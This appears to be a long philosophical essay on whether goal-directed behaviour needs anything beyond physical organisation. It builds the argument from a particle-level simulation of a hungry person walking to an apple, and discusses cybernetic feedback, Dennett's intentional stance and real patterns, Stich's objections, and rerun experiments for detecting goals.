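# Goal-Directed Behaviour as a Property of Physical Systems: The Simulated Human and the Apple

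## What is the argument from the simulated human and the apple?

The simulated human and the apple is a thought experiment about agency, the capacity to pursue goals. A computer simulates a human body and the room around it, particle by particle. The simulated person is hungry, crosses the room to an apple and eats it. The program has no instructions about hunger or apples and only moves particles according to physical rules. Yet anyone who examined the simulation at the right scale would find a person going after an apple. The argument's conclusion is that pursuing a goal requires only suitably arranged physical processes.

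The argument addresses an old puzzle about purpose. A stone falls because of what has already happened to it, whereas a person seems to cross a room for the sake of something that has not happened yet. Many people have thought that a soul or something else non-physical must explain the difference. Physicalism is the opposing view that physical facts fix everything about a person, including the mind. The argument starts from something close to physicalism and works out what it implies for goals. It also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because critics sometimes argue that AI systems have no goals since they are only programs.

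### From particles to a person

The computer stores a list of every particle's kind (and so its mass and charge), position and velocity. An adult body has about 10^28 atoms, so no existing computer could hold the list, let alone run the simulation, but the argument requires only that the computation be possible in principle.

Call the whole list at step t the state x(t). The program is a single rule F that turns each state into the next:

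x(t + 1) = F(x(t))

In the simplest version of an update, the computer adds up the forces that the other particles exert on each particle, changes the particle's velocity accordingly, and moves it a tiny distance in its new direction. It then repeats the process from the new list. If each update covers a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), simulating a ten-second walk takes 10^16 updates. Real atoms obey quantum mechanics, so an accurate F would be much more complicated and might include random draws, but the computer would still update the list step by step.

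A program of this sort is a low-level simulation, meaning a computation that updates the smallest modelled parts of a system by physical rules and has no variable for a belief, desire or goal. The same F updates the particles of the floor, the apple and the simulated brain. The program outputs the particle positions over time, x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, and none of them is labelled "apple".

To get from microscopic states to "a person is walking to an apple", an observer has to coarse-grain, which means describing many microscopic states as one larger-scale state. Some particles stay together in clusters. One cluster is round and about eight centimetres across, and another is much larger and has joints. The observer can replace each cluster with a few numbers, such as the position of its centre, and then calculate the distance d between the hand and the round cluster. An enormous number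 of particle arrangements share the value d = 40 centimetres, and the differences among them do not matter for this purpose. Over the whole run, d falls from a few metres to zero. The round cluster then breaks up, and most of it ends up in the stomach.

Somebody had to choose those variables. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) concludes from this that goal-directed behaviour exists only where observers define their variables in a way that creates goals, and that purposeful agents are therefore a mental construct. That may be too strong, but even if it is right, it applies to living people as much as to the simulation. A list of the atomic positions in a living person and an apple is just as unreadable until someone groups the atoms into a hand and an apple.

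### Goals and feedback

Goal-directed behaviour, in the sense used here, tends to bring about a particular outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. Movement that ends at an apple doesn't by itself count as pursuing the apple, since a ball that rolls into a ditch also ends up somewhere. *Machine wanting* identifies persistence and plasticity as the characteristic marks of goal-directed behaviour, meaning that the system can stray from its course and return to it.

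A small example in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* shows why the adjustment matters. One program plays noughts and crosses by searching ahead through the possible moves, and another reads its moves from a stored table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to any half-competent opponent. Only the searching program looks as if it is trying to win. On this view, we attribute a goal to a system in order to predict what it will do in new situations. So the claim that the simulated person is pursuing the apple covers not only the one recorded walk but also what F would have produced if someone had put a chair in the way. An experimenter could try a perturbation of that kind (a deliberate change, made to see whether the behaviour adjusts).

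Agency here means only the capacity for goal-directed behaviour. Philosophers have tended to start from human intentional action, which, as Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency*, makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, uses a similarly minimal notion, which includes behaviour that no explicit intention or reason guides. On the four-level scale in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), goal-directedness is the lowest level, below the ability to switch goals or to generate them, and discussions of morality and free will usually assume the highest. The argument from the apple does not settle whether a system is conscious or morally responsible, which are separate questions.

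In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow gave an early and influential answer to the question of how a purely physical thing could have a purpose. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

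"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition to reach, even though somebody designed it for a purpose. The paper explains purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it.

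Rosenblueth and colleagues give a human example close to that of the apple. A person who lifts a glass of water to drink selects a purpose, and the movements follow without a separate command to each muscle. In a patient with disease of the cerebellum (a part of the brain at the back of the skull), the hand swings in wider and wider arcs as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that steers towards a light goes wrong in the same way if its corrections overshoot. Because of this likeness, they suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

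This definition removed one standing objection to teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. Teleology had been discredited mainly because it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect. With feedback, the present distance between hand and apple is enough to guide the hand's next movement, so the future eating of the apple does not have to cause it. The 1943 paper concludes that teleology, defined this way, is not opposed to determinism.

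### The premises

The argument about the simulated human can now be put exactly.

1. A low-level simulation of a person near an apple behaves as that person would, in the actual circumstances and in altered ones.
2. The person's behaviour is goal-directed.
3. The program contains only physical rules.
4. If a system matches a goal-directed system both in its behaviour and in the internal organisation that produces the behaviour, then its behaviour is goal-directed too.
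5. Therefore goal-directed behaviour needs no ingredient beyond suitable physical organisation.

People who state the argument informally tend to leave out premise 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Someone could accept that the simulated body moves exactly as a person would and still say that the simulation only depicts a pursuit.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which assumes that physics fixes what a human body does. If a soul nudged the neurons in living people, the simulation would lack those nudges, and the simulated body might stand still or slump to the floor. The premise also assumes that a computer can calculate the physics closely enough, from an accurate enough starting state. The simulation does not have to match a real person particle for particle. Tiny errors grow, and after a few seconds the simulated atoms may be in quite different places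 from the real ones, but a simulated hungry person would still do the sort of thing hungry people do.

Both assumptions can be disputed. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* notes that nobody has proved a digital computer equivalent to an analog system, so it remains an assumption that a discrete machine can realise any physical process. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* questions whether physical determinism can fully explain acts, and considers whether independent laws might operate at the coarse-grained level without breaking the laws that govern the parts. The argument does not need strict determinism, since a program can draw random numbers wherever physics involves chance. Independent higher-level laws are a more serious problem. If they affect where the particles go, a program that contains only particle rules will get the person wrong, and premise 1 is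 false. Otherwise, the simulated person still reaches the apple.

Readers who accept a physical account of the body usually grant the premise quickly. A comment on the LessWrong post *questioning computationalism* presents the apple case with a different goal, regulating body temperature. The commenter imagines a perfect atom-level simulation of a person's body and reasons that the simulated cells would act just as the originals do, so the simulated person would keep adjusting simulated blankets to regulate a simulated body temperature.

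The second premise is hard to deny as long as "goal-directed" keeps its thin meaning, but it becomes contentious when agency includes more. Baker argues in *Why Computers Can't Act* that an agent must be able to form intentions, which require a first-person perspective that computers lack. Someone who agrees with Baker can still accept the second premise, since the living person meets her condition, but will deny that the simulation acts in her fuller sense. The argument as stated doesn't answer this objection, and doesn't need to, because it relies only on the thin meaning.

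The program in the third premise has no variable for a goal, but someone has to supply its starting state, x(0), which contains a complete brain with all the connections that a lifetime of eating has left in it. If the same program started with the particles of a boulder, no pursuit of anything would appear. The rules are the same for people and boulders, and the difference comes from how the matter is arranged, which is why the conclusion refers to suitable organisation.

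Under the fourth premise, two systems with the same organisation and behaviour cannot differ in whether they have goals. Critics who think a simulated goal is no more a goal than a simulated fire is hot will reject this. Those who think a system's history matters may reject it too. Räz argues that agency requires control, and that an agent comes to own the mechanism behind its actions only by learning, so newborn babies are not yet agents. The simulated adult starts with a brain shaped by learning, but the original person did that learning. Defenders of the argument could answer by starting the simulation at birth, so that the simulated human does its own learning.

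### Two claims

One might draw two different conclusions from the simulated human and the apple. The no-extra-ingredient claim is that agency requires nothing beyond suitable physical organisation. The behaviour-suffices claim is that how a system behaves, and how it would behave under changed conditions, settles whether it is an agent.

The example supports the first claim far more directly than the second. Light from the apple affects simulated retinas, simulated neurons pass signals along, and simulated muscles contract. The simulation therefore has the same internal structure as the person, at least at the level of organisation, where internal structure means the states and processes inside a system that produce its behaviour. Only the medium has changed, from flesh to computer memory. A test of whether internal structure matters would keep the behaviour and change the structure. The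 example keeps both, so it cannot show that behaviour suffices whatever the structure. This is also why premise 4 mentions organisation as well as behaviour. If it mentioned only behaviour, it would restate the behaviour-suffices claim, and the argument would assume what some readers take it to prove.

Someone can hold either claim without the other. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) locates goals in a system's physical cause-effect structure, with no appeal to anything non-physical, yet denies that anyone can infer agency from apparently goal-directed behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes a related complaint, that researchers who infer agency only from outward behaviour rely on a marker that can mislead them about what is happening inside the system. Conversely, someone who believes in souls could treat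 apparently goal-directed behaviour as conclusive, on the theory that only things with souls behave that way.

Much of the work on AI tends to focus on behaviour for practical reasons. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) counts AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Other researchers look for goals in a model's internal states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sorts attempts to detect goal-directedness into these two kinds, behavioural and mechanistic.

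The ambiguity goes back at least to 1943, when Rosenblueth and colleagues described their method as studying an object's outputs and how they relate to its inputs. They deliberately left out the object's internal organisation, which let them classify machines and animals together despite their great differences in structure. Yet their account of purpose is about how a system controls its behaviour, so *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a history of the subject, credits them with showing that goal-directedness is a structural property.

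Their examples show that a single observation may not reveal whether a movement is continuously guided. A machine insensitive to light may be set to run into a lamp, and a snake may strike too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Someone who saw either hit its target once could not tell whether it had been guided throughout. Moving the target halfway through would reveal the difference, so additional behavioural observations are enough in these cases. The behaviour-suffices claim is that such observations are always enough, and the apple example does not help decide whether that is true.

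### "It is only a program"

The argument is also meant to apply to AI. The simulated human is only a program, and it pursues an apple, so being only a program is not enough to show that a system lacks agency. Someone who objects that an AI system cannot have goals because it is only a program must either deny that the simulated human has a goal, which means rejecting one of the premises above, or name another way in which the AI system differs from the simulated human.

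*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this pattern of reasoning the Redescription Fallacy, which is the inference that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because its operations can be described in simpler terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. Whether a system has the capacity depends on whether its simple operations, suitably organised, amount to that capacity. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) extends the point to consciousness, but notes that a deflationary description does count against a capacity if it comes with evidence that a system of that description could never have it.

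Some objections that sound like "only a program" also include a better argument. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed to find things that appear blue and shoot them with a laser. The essay argues that the robot is not minimising anything; it follows its program, and people who see a goal there are interpreting. That argument alone would also deny the simulated human a goal. The essay's better argument is that even a carefully qualified goal would overfit the robot's behaviour, like a curve bent to pass through every data point. This does not apply to the person and the apple, because "wants to eat the apple" is a short description that remains useful when the apple rolls away.

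Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas algorithms work towards target functions they have been given. The simulated human does not fit neatly into this distinction. It runs as an algorithm, but nobody gave it a target function, and the hunger that sends it across the room arises from its simulated body. Many AI systems have been trained on an explicit objective and have no body to maintain, so Jaeger's objection may well apply to them even if it does not apply to the simulated human.

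The extension therefore removes one bad argument against agency in AI systems but gives no argument for it. The reason for thinking that the simulated human has a goal was that its behaviour and brain organisation closely matched a person's. An AI system that resembles the simulated human only in being a program resembles it no more than payroll software does.

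## Why does the intentional stance count the simulated human as an agent?

Someone who looked into the simulation could predict that the person will eat the apple without calculating the motion of any particle. The person is hungry, the apple is in plain view, and hungry people eat food they can see. Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on predictions of this kind, beginning with *Intentional Systems* (1971). Under that theory, the simulated human is an agent for the same reasons a living person is.

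### Three stances

Dennett uses "stance" to mean a strategy for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its material and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that this strategy always works in principle, but in practice the calculations quickly become impossible.

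Someone taking the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The prediction holds only while the clock is in working order. Predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics. The same strategy works for hearts and kidneys, because natural selection also produces designs.

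Taking the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. ("Intentional" here refers to intentionality, the philosophical term for the way a belief or desire is about something, and does not mean "deliberate".) Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. Its opponent cannot trace the currents through its circuits, and its program may be too complicated even for its designers to follow. The opponent does better to assume that the machine will find a good move, and then work out what a good move would be. Dennett calls anything that people can predict reliably and extensively in this way an intentional system.

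The predictor first decides to treat the system as rational, then assigns it the beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to attribute belief in all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then assigns the desires the system ought to have. For people, these start with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and extend to whatever the person thinks will serve those ends. Finally, the predictor works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

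The simulated human is facing the table with its eyes open, so it ought to believe that there is an apple there and that the floor in between is clear. The predictor attributes only beliefs that bear on what the human wants, which excludes a belief about the number of floorboards, even though the human could count them. The human has not eaten for hours, so it ought to want food and therefore want to be at the table. The predictor concludes that it will walk over, pick up the apple and bite into it. Dennett gives an almost identical example, in which a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, and anyone can predict that it will go towards the cheese.

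An observer can use the same few attributions to predict what the simulated human will do when circumstances change. If an experimenter puts a chair in the way, the simulated human should notice it and walk around it. If the experimenter hides the apple in a cupboard while the person is looking elsewhere, the observer should predict that the person will walk to the empty plate. This prediction requires attributing a false belief, which Dennett says needs a special explanation, usually one that shows how the false belief arose from true ones. In this case, the person correctly remembers seeing the apple on the plate and has no reason to think anyone has moved it.

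A law that linked stimuli directly to bodily movements would predict behaviour less well than the intentional stance does. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to get food by taking exactly four steps and pressing a bar with its nose. If the bar is an inch further away, such a law predicts that the mouse will jab its nose into empty air, whereas anyone who thinks that the mouse wants the food expects a fifth step.

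None of this depends on what the body is made of. Dennett's short explanation is that the strategy works on people because evolution has designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. The simulated human has no ancestors, but its starting state, x(0), is copied from a brain shaped by evolution and a lifetime's experience, so the strategy works on it for the same reason.

### What the Martians would miss

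The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do. It also seems to work on everything else, which would mean that its success proves little. A lectern, for example, stays put as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there. Dennett replies that these beliefs don't help us predict the lectern's behaviour, since we already knew it would do nothing and invented them to fit.

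*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes another objection to this answer, that the stance is observer-relative. If something counts as an agent only when we have no better way to predict it, it might not count as one for a cleverer observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who understand us as well as engineers understand a simple thermostat. They see Wall Street as a swarm of subatomic particles, and they can calculate days ahead which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling. From their point of view, it seems, we have no beliefs or desires.

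Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose one of them watches a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. The Martian predicts every movement of the fingers on the telephone and every vibration of the vocal cords. But this broker, or any of countless others, could have used different movements to place the order, and the market would have responded in much the same way. Someone who does not see that these movements are interchangeable has missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone who thinks that only one particular spark plug could make an engine run does not understand the engine.

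Dennett then has a Martian compete with a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen, and her side of the call suggests that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one with the bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the braking that saves the car from a collision five miles away. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. *Belief in Intelligence* describes the same situation, in which we can justifiably know the consequence of someone's actions without knowing what those actions will be.

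In the apple case, the computer running the simulation already does what the Martian does. It computes the position of every particle correctly without a variable for hunger. It doesn't record that the person could have gone round the table either way, or used either hand, and would still have eaten the apple.

The Martian could object that it can calculate those alternatives as well. Given enough time, it could work through every variant of the broker's telephone call and find that the market responds the same way each time. It would then have all the data and lack only the grouping of those variants, and a critic may doubt that a convenient grouping is a fact about the world. Dennett adds that Martians who observe, predict and make bets must treat themselves as intentional systems. This shows that they have the concept, but not that they are wrong to withhold it from us. Dennett still needs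 an account of what makes a pattern real rather than merely convenient, which he supplied ten years later.

### When is a pattern real?

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts from printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black squares side by side. A program then changes the colour of some dots at random. Sending a frame as a bit map, which states the colour of every dot in turn, takes 900 bits. If only a few dots have changed, the sender can instead give the rule and list the exceptions, which takes far fewer bits.

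Dennett adopts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

By this test, a pattern can survive a lot of noise. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them by number takes about ten bits each, or more than 2,000 bits in total. A code that exploits the known error rate needs only about 730 bits, plus a short statement of the rule, so it is still shorter than the bit map. As the share of wrong dots approaches half, the saving shrinks to zero and no pattern is left, even though the same program printed the frame.

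A pattern can exist even if it is visible only from a certain point of view. People spot the black squares at once, but they would miss them if the same noisy frame appeared as a string of hexadecimal digits. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we miss.

To get from dots to minds, Dennett uses John Horton Conway's Game of Life, which is less a game than a miniature universe. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of them on or off, and time advances in steps. Every cell has eight neighbours. Let s be the cell's present state (1 for on, 0 for off) and n the number of its neighbours that are on. Its next state s′ is then:

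s′ = 1 if n = 3
s′ = s if n = 2
s′ = 0 for any other n

This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and applying it predicts the next state of the grid without error. Some small arrangements of cells behave like objects. Five cells in the right shape form a glider, which reappears four steps later in the same shape but further along the diagonal. Another arrangement, an eater, can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. No cell moves, and gliders are not part of the rule. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can still predict much of what will happen without checking the cells, but the prediction can fail because stray debris can break these patterns.

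An engineer could in principle use such parts to build a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Dennett quotes William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing one would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the cells would blur together for anyone far enough away to see the whole screen.

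Since the machine can run any program, it can play chess against itself. An observer who worked out which streams of gliders stand for which moves could predict the next stream by finding White's best move. Otherwise, the observer would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

### How closely the apple case matches

The simulated human has much the same structure as the Life chess player. The grid corresponds to the list x(t), Conway's rule to the update rule F, and checkmate to eating the apple. Neither rule includes a goal, and in both cases an observer who finds the right level of description can predict in seconds what would otherwise take an enormous calculation. Dennett makes the comparison with real bodies, noting that we easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick, though nobody could trace the photons from the brick to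 the eye and the signals from there to the muscles.

The chess program and the simulated human differ in how the goal got into the starting state. A programmer wrote the chess program, so an engineer who examined it at the level of the Turing machine would find symbols for board positions and instructions for comparing moves, and could work out the machine's goal from them. The simulated brain has no programmer, and it may contain no distinct symbol for the apple. The apple is therefore a harder test of Dennett's view, because the observer cannot rely on a programmer's specification.

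In another respect, the apple case is easier than the chess case. The glider streams represent chess moves only under a code that the observer has to guess, but anyone who has identified the simulated hand and apple can watch them get closer. However, chess inside a computer is arguably still chess, while a simulated apple cannot feed anyone. The philosopher John Searle's objection to simulated minds relies on this sort of difference.

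Dennett's definition needs some care in both cases, because the goal shortens only a coarse-grained record of the run, such as where the hands, feet and apple are from moment to moment. The full record already has a far shorter description that does not mention goals, since the starting state and the rule, with any random numbers the rule uses, are enough to regenerate the entire run exactly. "The person goes to the apple and eats it" leaves out almost everything about the particles, and the list of exceptions needed to correct it would be enormous.

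Dennett allows for this, since he thinks we often want an inexact copy that keeps the pattern we care about. When he marvels at the saving in the Life world, he means the work of prediction rather than the length of the description. The physical rule is short but takes an enormous amount of work to apply, while the goal gives rough answers with almost none. By that measure, the simulated human's goal easily qualifies.

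### Is the goal in the system or in the description?

Critics have charged Dennett with instrumentalism, the view that talk of beliefs and goals is a tool for making predictions and does not describe anything real. His early writing invites the charge. *Intentional Systems* defines an intentional system by how somebody tries to predict and explain its behaviour. Dennett adds that doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs are misplaced, because his definition never claimed that it does.

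Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), written before "Real Patterns", collects further passages. In one, Dennett calls beliefs "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. In another, he classes them as abstracta (constructs that help with calculation) rather than illata (entities that a theory posits as parts of the world).

Some readers sympathetic to the intentional stance, such as jbkjr (2021) in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, accept that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. If so, the simulated human has its goal only relative to somebody's way of predicting it. The same is true of a living person, so the comparison between them still holds.

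"True Believers" gives a firmer answer than the early essay. Dennett argues that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Astrologers also find patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarks in "Real Patterns" that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, although some people have by selling them. People often bet successfully on what others will do by considering their beliefs and desires.

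Dennett also denies that beliefs and goals have no causal effects. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, because it more reliably leads people in New York to believe that lunch is free. The sign's meaning affects the crowd more than the colour of its lettering does. For Dennett, a variable that changes the outcome in this way is a cause. In the simulation, an experimenter could stop the walk by convincing the person that the apple was wax. A spoken warning or a written note would work equally well, though the two have little in common at the level of particles.

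Dennett calls his realism mild, and it allows for conflicting interpretations of the same person. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Each predicts most of what she does and dismisses different failures as noise. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that the outcome need not show whose interpretation was better overall, and that no deeper fact would settle which beliefs are really hers. *True Believers* had treated such rival interpretations as practically negligible for human beings.

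In the apple case, two observers could disagree about whether the person wants the apple out of hunger or mainly to please a host, and both could still expect the person to eat it. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) attributes such difficulties to the concepts themselves, which have meaning only in approximate theories and fail when someone demands a precise verdict for every possible state of the world.

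Stich objects to the assumption that agents are rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we assume that he is bad at sums, not that he has odd beliefs about the value of a quarter. A perfectly rational agent could not be bad at sums. Desires can be irrational too. Stich describes a man who buys a chocolate bar even though he knows that chocolate gives him a week of painful hives, and the simulated human might likewise want an apple that it knows will harm it.

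Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards in the light of experience. Stich prefers to drop the ideal and measure other people against ourselves. The choice matters little in the apple example, because both methods predict that the simulated human will walk to the table, and behaviour can be goal-directed even if the goal is unwise.

Stich's realist reply is more serious. On his account, a belief is a functional state that helps to cause what the believer does. If brains turned out to lack the organisation this requires, there would be no beliefs, however accurately we could predict behaviour by attributing them.

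He supports this with Dennett's own example. Suppose we discovered that some people were organic puppets that Martians controlled remotely. Dennett concedes that this would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. But their behaviour would be as predictable as before, so by Dennett's definition nothing should have changed.

A puppet that walked to an apple would look like a hungry person, even though its controllers had decided to walk it there. This is a strong objection to any purely predictive standard of agency. Dennett could reply that the goal belongs to the puppet and its controllers together, but then he would be considering what produces the behaviour and not only how well someone can predict it. The simulated human differs from the puppet because its movements come from its own simulated brain. A realist of Stich's sort can therefore accept it as an agent too, provided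 that functional states in a simulation count as real ones.

### Which of the two claims does Dennett's view support?

Dennett's view supports the claim that a physical system needs no extra ingredient to be goal-directed. He stresses that a purely physical system can be so complex and organised that we have to treat it as if it had beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. The physical, design and intentional stances are three ways of describing the same object, and switching between them adds nothing to it.

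He also thinks that an intentional explanation leaves something unexplained. A theorist who mentions signals or commands in the brain takes out a "loan of intelligence" by assuming that something there is clever enough to understand them. The theorist must eventually explain how parts that understand nothing can do the job. The simulation relies on no such intelligence, since F only moves particles. This does not explain how the brain does the job, but it rules out a hidden reader or commander.

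However, the stance cannot establish physicalism by itself. Dennett describes it as neutral on the question, and a body steered by a soul might be just as predictable as one without a soul. The argument's first premise still needs independent support.

Dennett also accepts something very close to the behaviour-suffices claim. In *True Believers*, he says that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. His 1988 summary of the theory, reproduced in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*, counts any such system as an intentional system "whatever its innards".

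Stich recounts Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as desired. Sally gives the same outputs as Ruth for the same inputs but uses a different strategy to compute them, and her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Mary's beliefs and desires are equally useful for predicting the actions of all three, so they are alike from the intentional stance.

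The simulated human corresponds to Ruth, so the example doesn't settle whether Sally is an agent. Someone who adopts Dennett's definition will count her as one too, and can drop the requirement about internal organisation from the argument's fourth premise.

Dennett thinks a system's internal structure is relevant. Small additions to a system's abilities tend to multiply its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, so anything with a person's full range of behaviour would need to be organised very economically. Rich behaviour is therefore evidence about internal structure, even though his definition requires no particular structure.

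Dennett thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that the brain has a language of thought, with internal states that correspond to beliefs roughly one by one. He holds that the pattern in behaviour is real whether or not the brain has such states, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs would not be real unless the pattern also showed up in the brain.

In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Rohin Shah points out that if being an agent just means that the intentional stance predicts a system well, we still need to explain why it should keep doing so in circumstances nobody has observed. jbkjr agrees that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. We can make those assumptions about the simulated human because its brain is organised like a person's, and people keep looking for food when somebody moves the furniture. If nobody has examined a system's workings, we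 can base predictions only on its past behaviour.

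## How could a goal be found in the simulation's output?

Besides studying past behaviour, someone running the simulation can stop it, move the apple and start it again to see what the person does. A living person would remember the previous attempt, but the simulated human can begin every run in exactly the same state. Any difference between runs therefore comes from the experimenter's change or, if F includes random draws, from chance.

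### The rerun procedure

The experimenter takes five steps.

1. Choose which particles count as the human. Everything inside the skin will do for now.
2. Coarse-grain the output into variables such as the positions of the body, the apple and the furniture.
3. Propose an outcome as the goal. "The person eats the apple" becomes a function g(x), which equals 1 if most of the apple is in the person's stomach and 0 otherwise. In the original run, g(x(0)) = 0 and g(x(T)) = 1, where T is the last step.
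4. Rerun the simulation with a change. Take the list at some step s, edit it to make a new list x′(s), and apply F from there.
5. See whether the outcome still comes about, and by what route. A detour takes longer, so the new run may need more steps than the old one.

To move the apple, the experimenter adds the same displacement to the position of every particle in it and clears the air from its new place, since overlapping atoms would fly apart. Even a tiny edit changes where individual atoms end up, so it is worth doing control runs that only jostle a few air molecules. If the person eats the apple in nearly all of those, a failure to eat it after a more substantial change is evidence that the change caused the failure.

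### Five changes

Suppose the experimenter moves the apple to the windowsill before the person has looked for it. If the person walks to the table anyway, the apple was not guiding the walk. The person may have been heading for the table, or carrying out a fixed series of steps. If the person goes to the windowsill, both of those explanations are wrong.

Next, the experimenter puts the apple back and blocks the path with a chair. If the person keeps walking into the chair, they may be following a simple rule, such as "reduce the distance to the apple at every step". Moving away from the apple for a moment to get round the chair would break that rule.

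*Levels of Agency Demo* (2024), an interactive web page, has a small version of these two tests. Three programs each steer a blue marker to green food, and at first they behave identically. Moving the food reveals that one program contains only a single instruction, "right". The other two still behave alike until the visitor draws a wall, which shows that one plans a route and the other just heads towards the food.

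Hiding the apple tests whether the person is responding to information about the apple or to the apple itself. A magnet attracts a nail just as strongly when a cloth covers the nail. If the experimenter shuts the apple in a cupboard without the person seeing, and the person goes to the empty plate, as the intentional stance predicts, the apple was not pulling them. The person doesn't eat, so g stays at 0, yet this run supports the claim that they were trying to get the apple, especially if they start opening cupboards. If they went straight to the right cupboard, the experimenter would have to look for some other influence, such as smell.

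Replacing the apple with a red rubber ball tests whether the person's goal is to reach the apple or to eat it. The person may well cross the room in either case, because the ball looks like an apple from a distance. If they pick it up and put it down again, reaching a round red object was not what they wanted, and if they chew and swallow it, they are not pursuing food in particular.

Finally, the experimenter can feed the person first, by starting the run an hour earlier with a large lunch on the table. If the person then ignores the apple, eating is not a simple reflex triggered by the sight of an apple. If they eat it anyway, hunger was not the only reason for eating.

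A goal-directed system does not have to reach the outcome in every rerun. The description "the person is hungry and wants to eat the apple" predicts success when the apple moves or a chair is in the way, and particular kinds of failure when the apple is hidden, fake or no longer wanted. Counting only successes would give a machine that force-fed people apples a higher score than the hungry person. Even if all five results come out as expected, several descriptions of the goal remain possible, including "eat the apple", "eat something" and "stop being hungry". Choosing among them requires a numerical comparison of how well each predicts the reruns.

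### Why a single recording is weaker evidence

An observer with only a recording of the original walk could not rule out most of these alternatives. *Defining optimization* points out that someone could take any trajectory and argue that the system had been optimising for the exact outcome that occurred.

Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, tried to work out how much a passive observer can learn from one sequence of observations. Like Dennett's test for real patterns, their measure of apparent goal-directedness uses compression: it is the length of the recorded data minus its length after compression with an ordinary program such as gzip. A thrown ball scores highly because the equations of motion compress its flight path.

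To exclude the ball, Biehl and Polani add a second requirement, apparent action. The same observation must be followed by different things at different times, and nothing in the observer's memory may predict the difference. An observer who remembers the previous frame can work out the ball's speed and direction, and so predict its flight. A thief trying one combination after another on a safe passes both tests. The tests are useful for describing how things look to an observer, which is all Biehl and Polani set out to do. But a clockwork figure with an irregular, patterned routine could also pass, and only moving the apple would show that it wasn't seeking the apple.

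A longer recording is better because it captures more accidents that change the person's situation, as an experimenter would. Over a month of meals, apples roll off tables and people leave chairs in the way. However, the observer has to wait for the right accidents, and several things may change at once. If the person leaves the apple alone on a day when they have both eaten lunch and caught a cold, the observer cannot tell from the recording which made the difference.

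The observer would be much better off with the full particle list for a single step and the rule F, because they could then start a new run and test any change.

### Persistence and plasticity

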